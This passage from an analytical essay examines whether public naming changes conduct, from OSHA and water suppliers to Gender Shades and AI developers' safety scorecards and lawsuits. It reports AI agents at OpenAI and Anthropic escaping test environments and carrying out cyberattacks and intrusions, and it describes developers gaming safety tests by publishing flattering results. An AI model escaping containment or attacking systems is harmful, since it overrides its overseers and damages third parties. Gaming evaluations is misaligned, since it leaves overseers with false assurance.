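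Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted Johnson's conclusion. He told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with fewer injuries. The penalty threshold largely addresses this objection, because those other influences should be the same on both sides of it. Foulke had a stronger objection to the policy's coverage. An employer with a hundred minor violations might never get a penalty large enough for a release, so the policy missed some of the workplaces with the most problems. OSHA dropped the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

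### Water suppliers that had to report their own violations

Since the late 1990s, American law has required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and on any drinking water rules the supplier has broken. Larger suppliers must mail the report. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, starting several years before the requirement. They estimated that suppliers required to mail the report reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

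Water customers can seldom switch suppliers, so if the estimate is right, public naming can work even when customers can't leave. This may be because they complain to managers or local politicians, or because managers dislike admitting a violation.

Direct mailing may matter less than the Massachusetts study implies. In a later study covering more than one state, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found that disclosure overall reduced violations by about 33%. In some of their models, direct mailing and online posting appeared to reduce violations further, but the evidence for this was less robust. Suppliers may have responded mainly to the requirement to disclose, regardless of how the information reached customers.

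The weak point of both studies is that they count recorded violations, which water suppliers can partly control. *Sampling Out* examined more than 500 Massachusetts suppliers from 1993 to 2003. The rule on coliform bacteria limited the share of samples that could be contaminated, so some suppliers could avoid a violation by testing more often. If three of 50 samples were contaminated, for example, 25 more clean samples would lower the share from 6% to 4%, although the water would be no cleaner. The suppliers that stood to gain most from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and without those samples there would have been significantly more violations.

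If the suppliers that had to mail reports also increased this extra testing, part of the 30% to 44% reduction was cosmetic. AI developers can similarly improve their records through their choice of which safety tests to run and report. For example, a developer can run a test under several conditions and publish the most flattering result without changing the model.

A water supplier also has to notify the households it serves, whereas the incident reports AI developers file under SB 53 stay confidential.

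### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Rating agencies name poor performers without accusing them of breaking any law. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings published for investors. When a major agency extended its ratings to more companies, the study compared those it had newly rated with others it had not. An earlier draft, *Shamed and Able*, covered more than 650 American companies.

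According to a summary in Chicago Booth Review (2015), companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel found the largest improvements among poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply. Theirs is the only study discussed here that directly tests whether the cost of a fix affects the response.

The main reason for caution is that the agency did not assign poor ratings at random. A company with high emissions has more waste to eliminate and may have been about to eliminate it anyway. Comparing poorly rated companies with unrated ones helps only if the unrated ones had similar room to improve.

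Ratings can also make conduct worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of early ratings by KLD Research & Analytics, one of the first agencies to rate companies on environmental and social performance. Companies with favourable ratings later performed worse. The result concerns praise, so it doesn't show that criticism backfires. But publishing a ranking means praising some companies as well as criticising others, so high-ranked companies may become complacent even if low-ranked ones improve. The same could happen with the scorecards that researchers and campaign groups publish on frontier AI developers.

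### Gender Shades

The nearest AI equivalent began with Gender Shades, an audit by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained photographs of members of national parliaments. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin, a much better balance than in the test sets commonly used at the time, some of which were more than three-quarters male. The software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

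Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++ software. The version they sent did not name the companies. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three.

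IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named. The table shows each company's overall error rate and the gap between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

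| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between groups, May 2017 | Gap between groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
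| Amazon | no | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

The three named companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

### Did the naming cause the improvement?

The first audit, Gender Shades, clearly influenced at least IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to it when they announced their new versions, and IBM's came out within two weeks of the first press coverage. Few accusations against AI companies have led to a response that was this quick and that outsiders could measure.

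The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody tested either company in 2017 and so we can't tell whether they improved. Amazon misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. If its error rate in 2017 was 50%, it improved by about 19 points without being named, slightly more than IBM did, but if the rate was already 31%, it didn't improve at all. IBM was also not far ahead of Kairos in August 2018, with an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women against 22.5%.

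The two comparison companies had also been exposed to the audit. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, including through an article by its chief executive. They chose Amazon after news that it was promoting its software to police forces. A proper comparison group would have consisted of similar companies that had not heard of the audit, which was hardly possible in such a small industry.

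It is also unclear whether publicity was necessary. IBM had its new version ready 14 days after the New York Times article, so it had probably started work during the private notice period. It may have acted because it expected bad publicity, or because its engineers wanted to fix the fault once the researchers had told them about it. Warning the companies privately and never naming them might have achieved some of the same improvement.

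A company could have improved its score without improving its product as much. The researchers had not released the benchmark photographs to the public or the companies before the second test, which made it harder to train software on them. But the original paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the test, and IBM did. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

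Despite the improvement on one task, face recognition remained less accurate for some racial groups on another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

The companies had little reason to resist the fix. They appear to have relied mostly on more varied training photographs, and their software became more accurate overall, which benefited customers. In the decision rule, G (the gain from continuing the conduct) was therefore close to zero or even negative, so even a small reputational loss could have been enough to prompt the change. The fix harmed other people, though. To diversify its data, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site,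 and the people in them had not consented to the use of their photographs for face recognition.

### Amazon's response

Amazon, by contrast, defended its face recognition product when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, criticised it. The company replied that life would be much worse if society outlawed inventions because some people might abuse them. The ACLU also sent Amazon a letter from shareholders that cited Gender Shades and asked the company to stop selling the technology to police.

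Buolamwini and Gebru had found a defect that a company could fix by improving its product, whereas agreeing to the ACLU's demands would have required Amazon to end its sales to the police.

Amazon paused police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it, and IBM left the face recognition market. All three acted during nationwide protests over racial justice, about two years after Gender Shades came out. The audit had given campaigners and legislators evidence to cite, but the timing suggests the protests were the more immediate cause. Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 study measured Amazon's error rate only once, so it does not show whether the rate fell after they named the company.

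### When naming has worked

In the successful cases, the fault had a clear measure, such as an error rate or a count of violations, and somebody repeated the measurement later. The fix was usually cheap, like a guardrail or a more varied set of photographs. People close to the company, such as workers, customers or competitors, heard about the fault and could respond.

The evidence that these features cause companies to change their conduct is uneven. Chatterji and Toffel tested whether the cost of a fix mattered, and Johnson tested whether local workers' power did. The first two features may be common simply because researchers can't study conduct that nobody measures. Naming may sometimes work without a clear measure, but there would be no data to show it. Legal penalties backed the workplace and water rules but not the environmental ratings or Gender Shades, so penalties do not seem essential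 when the fix is cheap.

Some frontier safety promises meet all four conditions. Anyone can check whether a developer published a promised safety framework or system card (its report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), and can check again for the next model. Writing the document costs little compared with training the model, and the few leading developers follow each other's announcements closely. Naming should be most effective when a developer fails to publish a document it promised. But a company can satisfy its critics with a thin document, just as a water supplier could take extra samples.

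The conditions are much harder to meet for the conduct the documents describe. There is no agreed measure of whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough, and outsiders can't regularly inspect a developer's internal work. Some fixes are also expensive. A developer that delays a model because its safeguards are inadequate may lose customers to a competitor. None of the companies in the Gender Shades audit had to make that sacrifice.

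The rules on chip diversion specify which sales need a licence, but no public body regularly counts the chips that reach barred buyers the way OSHA counts violations. A fall in smuggling cases could mean that fewer people are smuggling, that they are hiding it better, or that investigators are busy elsewhere.

How easily a seller can comply depends on its business. A manufacturer or distributor with a large lawful business can check its customers more carefully at modest cost, and its employees, investors and lawful customers may react if it doesn't. A trading firm that exists to smuggle chips would have to close to comply. Its buyers already know where the chips are going, so they would learn nothing from a press release that would make them stop buying.

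## Who can make an AI developer pay for a bad reputation

OSHA's press releases had the most effect where unions were strong, because unions could act on the news. An AI developer depends on customers, employees, investors and suppliers of computing power, and answers to regulators. Each group learns different things about the developer, and some can punish it much faster than others.

### Campaigns that bypass the government

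Campaigners often try to turn these groups against a company instead of asking the government to act. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) describes how the two sides compete for public support, bargain over a settlement and then have to maintain it without a court. In an example from the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), Greenpeace targeted Coca-Cola over HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, and the company announced that it would stop using them in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

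The company does better to concede if the campaign would harm it more than doing what the campaigners ask, provided that they can call off the campaign once it concedes. The demand also has to be specific enough for both sides to tell whether the company has met it.

Campaigners for cage-free eggs could put effective pressure on food companies because a company can work out how much more the eggs will cost. By the campaigners' own count, 88% of the companies whose deadlines had passed kept their promise to switch. An AI developer asked to delay a model can't easily estimate the most it could lose, since it might fall behind its competitors. But competition can also make a bad reputation more damaging, because angry customers and engineers can go to a competitor.

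Some campaigners threaten companies and others offer to help them. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) presents a model in which a bigger threat from a confrontational group makes companies compete harder to work with a cooperative one. A developer facing a hostile campaign might therefore invite a friendlier research group to test its AI models. The testing could lead to real improvements, or merely let the developer benefit from the group's reputation.

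Governments can influence a campaign even when activists never appeal to them. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a company that regulates itself to head off a regulator, while activists keep up a boycott to make regulation more likely. Under those conditions, a boycott could matter even if the company lost few sales. Both models are theoretical, so they show how pressure could work but don't measure whether it does.

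The groups with some power over an AI developer differ as follows.

| Group | What it can observe | What it can withhold or impose | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | News reports and the product's behaviour | Subscriptions and use | The same day |
| Business customers | Service problems, contract terms, security reviews | Use and renewals | Days, or when a contract ends |
| Employees and recruits | Internal tests and decisions | Their work and their silence | Days to months |
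| Investors | Accounts and managers' disclosures | New money | The next funding round, or the same day if the shares trade |
| Computing suppliers | Use, payments and some technical details | Chips and data centres | Often years, because contracts are long |
| Insurers | Answers to their questions, past claims | Cover | Usually the next renewal |
| Regulators and legislators | Documents they can demand | Investigations, penalties and new rules | Days for a threat, often years for a penalty |

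### Consumers and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

The clearest consumer backlash against an AI developer involved no violation. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after it refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of its Claude models, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. The deal was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026).

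Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones at a 295% higher rate on the Saturday than on the Friday, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a post for the data firm Sensor Tower. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads.

These percentages are large partly because few people delete an app on a normal day. Without knowing the usual number of removals, nobody can tell what share of ChatGPT's users left. Sensor Tower's figures for the next two days show much smaller changes. ChatGPT's worldwide downloads fell by 4% on Sunday and 3% on Monday, while its daily users rose by 3% on Monday. Its mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with former ChatGPT users, ChatGPT would have lost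 less than 2% of its own.

OpenAI kept the contract but changed its terms. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would add language ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract modification to use its models. He conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement.

This outcome fits the bargaining rule. At $20 a month each, about 830,000 subscribers would have to leave for a year to cost OpenAI $200 million in revenue. Changing some wording cost far less than giving up the contract, so a smaller revolt could be enough to secure the change. But some OpenAI employees had also publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use, and Altman may have been more worried about losing them than subscribers.

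Consumers could switch easily in this case because a competitor had just refused the terms they objected to. Switching was much less easy after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so a customer could not punish one of them by moving to the other.

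### Business customers and revenue

Companies that buy AI models can ask about security before they sign a contract. Many pay by usage, so they can cut their spending quickly, although moving software to a different model takes work. They usually care most about their own data and operations. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had not affected its customers' data, its products or their availability, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The customer datasets that the agents reached belonged to Hugging Face's customers.

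OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing. A press report in mid-August 2026 put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $40 billion. On 29 September Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that number. Growth of up to 75% in less than seven weeks is so fast that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Even an exact figure for OpenAI's revenue growth couldn't rule out losses from bad publicity. If revenue would have grown by 60% without the incident but grew by 50% with it, the company lost substantial revenue while still reporting record sales. Fast growth does show that new customers and existing ones who bought more added more revenue than the company lost from any customers who left. Managers may then feel little pressure to change.

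Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after it disclosed in July that its own models had carried out intrusions. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so growth fell from roughly 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

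Mowshowitz offers better explanations for the slowdown than bad publicity. OpenAI had released an impressive model, users disliked several of Anthropic's models, and one of those Anthropic models had problems with data retention. Demand may also be seasonal. Business customers evidently can punish a developer within a quarter, but they seem to do so mainly over product quality.

### Employees and recruits

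Employees see tests and decisions that outsiders can't. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace and can work for a competitor, so their departure harms the developer. However, many are granted shares or share options that become theirs only after they have stayed for some time, and a company can use that to keep them quiet.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

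In this case, naming led OpenAI to correct its conduct within six days, before any regulator had publicly taken up the matter. Giving up the agreements cost OpenAI little money, and current employees had a direct interest in the outcome because they would one day leave too. The correction also raised q, the chance in the decision rule that someone would publicly name OpenAI for a later violation, because former employees could now speak without risking their shares.

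Employees have had less visible success in influencing the speed of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the companies endorsed it. A company gives up nothing by endorsing such a letter if it doesn't have to slow down before its competitors do. In its prospectus three months later, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but, on Mowshowitz's reading, would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Because the signatories worked for competing companies that all said they agreed, no single company stood out as the one to blame.

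A reputation for safety can also attract staff, which gives a developer something to lose. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and resigned later the same year. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. An employee who believes that has little reason to join a competitor, so the developer loses a researcher without its rivals gaining one.

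Employees who can't change their employer's mind can still supply evidence to someone with more power. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning by current and former employees about a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

### Investors, suppliers and insurers

Investors can refuse to give a developer more money, but that threat is weak against a company that already has plenty. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its founders also hold a special class of shares that will let them largely control the company indefinitely. Outside shareholders could sell in protest, but they probably couldn't replace the people in charge.

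Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, so these warnings show what Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered possible, but not how large a loss the company expects.

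Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If that is right, a careless developer suffers only part of the damage to reputation that it causes, and its competitors suffer the rest. Each developer then has too little reason to be careful, but it also has a reason to want rules that bind the others.

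Investors may also punish caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that stock analysts might decide Anthropic was too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. A public listing would at least let researchers run event studies on a company whose main business is AI, comparing how its share price responds to a safety accusation and to a delayed model.

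Companies that supply computing power could badly hurt a developer by cutting it off, but they would need a strong reason to give up the income. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times. But some suppliers sell competing AI models, so they might welcome an excuse to favour their own.

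A large customer can push a developer to weaken its safety commitments. Anthropic lost business when the Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing to loosen safeguards. An estimate of the reputational harm from breaking a safety promise should also count the business some customers would withdraw if the developer kept it.

Insurers could, in principle, charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. They can ask detailed questions that the public can't, and they have their own money at stake. But they usually reconsider the price only when a policy is renewed, and a developer with over $100 billion in cash can pay for many accidents itself. Little is known publicly about the terms developers get, so it is hard to tell whether any insurer has changed a developer's conduct.

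### Regulators and the Grok scandal

Regulators can act against a company even when its customers are content, and public opinion influences regulators even when it doesn't affect sales. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These adults can vote, even though most of them can't do much to a developer as customers.

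In January 2026, regulators in several countries confronted xAI, which then ran Grok, and the social network X, both controlled by Elon Musk. Users of X were getting Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised images.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users post growing numbers of the images on X |
| 2 January 2026 | News outlets cover the images widely; India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers refer the matter to prosecutors |
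| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's Attorney General opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing |

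The timing suggests that official threats mattered more than embarrassment. Both restrictions came after officials had set deadlines or opened investigations. The first came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and left the tool available to anyone who paid, which did little to answer the critics but may have given X something to show the regulator. The second, stricter restriction followed two national blocks and a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

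Publicity was probably still necessary, because officials learned from it what was happening and it made inaction embarrassing for them. It is unclear from this case what press coverage would have achieved by itself, since officials reacted within hours of the widest coverage. The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January could still get it to produce sexualised images of people who had not consented.

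Governments also have reasons to hold back. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI despite the financial risk to a state that depends so heavily on two companies.

### How a promise becomes a legal liability

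Under American consumer protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A regulator can therefore pursue a developer that falsely led customers to believe it had run a safety test, even if the test was voluntary.

A developer that sincerely promised in 2024 to test every model and changes its mind in 2026 has not necessarily deceived anyone. It runs a greater risk of being found deceptive if it keeps advertising the promise after it stops keeping it, because it is then making a false statement about its current conduct. Careful wording reduces that risk. Anthropic (2026) describes on its website how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and it would be hard to prove that a company was not working towards something.

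California's case against OpenAI takes this approach. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts the more than 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed to the public. Concealing incidents can look like deception once investigators find them, but this difference doesn't prove deception, since the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

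Other states had already used similar laws over ChatGPT. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards for vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. Later that month, Texas sued both OpenAI and Altman under its deceptive trade practices law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. These remain allegations, and OpenAI says it has added protections for younger users and wants industry-wide standards.

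According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), besides fines, the states want to limit OpenAI's development of AI models that can improve themselves, unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, a case about misleading advertising would restrict research in a way that no American safety law does.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. According to an unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC could use the marketing and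 incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The same source said the FTC planned to make top executives testify. By the end of November the FTC had announced no charges or settlement.

An FTC case would probably start with a modest penalty or none. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order that forbids the company to mislead people again. Breaking that order can bring large fines. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. For an AI developer, the first case could matter mainly because it would turn voluntary promises into duties enforced by fines.

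Selling shares to the public creates a second kind of liability. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. If a prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, those who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, as The State of AI points out, but its statements on the subject in a prospectus carry legal liability.

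Frank warnings protect a company because investors can't easily complain about a danger it told them to expect, but the warnings have to be accurate. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a security problem as a mere possibility when it had already happened. A developer that warns that its agents "could" break into other organisations therefore has to disclose any break-ins that have already happened, and Anthropic's prospectus does cite recent incidents.

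When shareholders sue a developer for misleading them, their damages depend on how far the share price fell when the truth came out. An accusation that reduces a developer's value by billions could therefore lead to a shareholder lawsuit over the fall, in addition to the loss of trust among customers or investors.

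## AI developers accused of breaking safety promises

Researchers began grading AI developers on safety in 2023, within months of the developers' first promises to the White House. Some have since regraded the same companies, which makes it possible to check whether bad grades led to improvement. Campaigners and legislators have also accused individual developers of breaking specific promises, usually by releasing a model without a promised document or safeguard.

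### How researchers grade a promise

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had agreed to. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which staff could access the weights. Each of the 16 signatories received one point or none for each indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores they disagreed on.

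OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.

A company scored zero on an indicator if Wang and colleagues found no document showing that it had kept that part of the promise. They counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. They argued that it was fair to judge companies on what they disclosed, because the companies had made high-profile public promises and said they supported transparency. The rule lets any company raise its score by publishing more.

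Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so a score of zero on any of the others doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

The scoring was also sometimes too generous. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, largely because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

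Vague promises are easy to keep. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, thought that even a reward scheme that excluded many problems with AI models arguably complied.

Any grade based on public documents has another weakness, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), because those documents rarely show the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper recommends that independent auditors examine confidential records and interview staff, as financial auditors do.

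### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wang and colleagues graded the companies only once, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index has come out three times. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs it with researchers elsewhere. The index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

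| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted a report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | none requested | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that scoring can change what developers disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, published six months earlier. In 2023, however, the researchers searched for information the companies had already published, whereas in 2024 they asked each company for a report, which could include new information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

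The companies wrote those reports for the index, so the index almost certainly caused many of the disclosures, but it's less clear that embarrassment caused them. A company may disclose something because a researcher asks, and the 14 companies that agreed to take part may have been the ones with the least to hide.

The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a 17-point decrease, but part of that decrease came from the harder test. Some companies did disclose less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

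Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 sent reports (74%). In 2025 they contacted 23, and only seven did (30%). Developers gave reasons for refusing, including that their staff were too busy. After being graded repeatedly, some companies may have learned that it was easier not to answer.

Seeing a draft score seems to have helped the companies that engaged improve their disclosures. In 2025 the researchers privately sent every company its provisional score and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Many of these changes may have only clarified existing information. As in the Gender Shades audit, companies responded before the results were public.

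Eleven of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing adequate about the security of their model weights by the end of 2024, but eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published adequate information. Wan and colleagues attribute this improvement partly to new disclosures prompted by the index. However, only two of the eleven companies, IBM and Meta, were also in the 2025 index, so the comparison can show improvement by at most two of them. Wan and colleagues also run the index, although this put them in a good position to see which disclosures were new.

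Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon's history fits this, since its score rose from 12 in 2023 to 39 in 2025, but Meta's does not, since it fell from first to last among the six companies scored in all three editions.

### The AI Safety Index

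The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts reads evidence about each company and grades the company in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. The overall score is the average of the six grades. For the 2026 edition, seven experts used 37 indicators, which had no fixed weights.

The table compares scores from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* with those from the 2026 edition, published a year later. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

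| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | -0.58 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

Six of the seven companies improved, but the average grade rose by only 0.07, less than a quarter of the step from a C to a C+. The institute had changed some indicators and added a panel member, and the grades depend on the experts' judgement. A difference this small could come from any of these factors.

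The most recent six months look worse. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, the grades of four companies fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune article about the winter edition, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for some of the worst grades possible. Meta then improved while DeepSeek and xAI both fell to an F, so publicity about the winter edition does not explain the pattern. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

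Meta's grade in the index rose from an F in the first edition, in 2024, to a D and later a D+, and the index may have contributed to that improvement. The institute credits Meta with publishing a more detailed safety framework, but also notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company preparing to comply with the law would have made the same change without being graded.

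An earlier scorecard shows how hard these causes are to separate. In October 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, scored six companies on 42 practices recommended by the British government. Scores ranged from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic, the only company that had published a policy for handling increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since published one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing theirs when the review came out, and all three companies later promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish one.

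### Google's late model card

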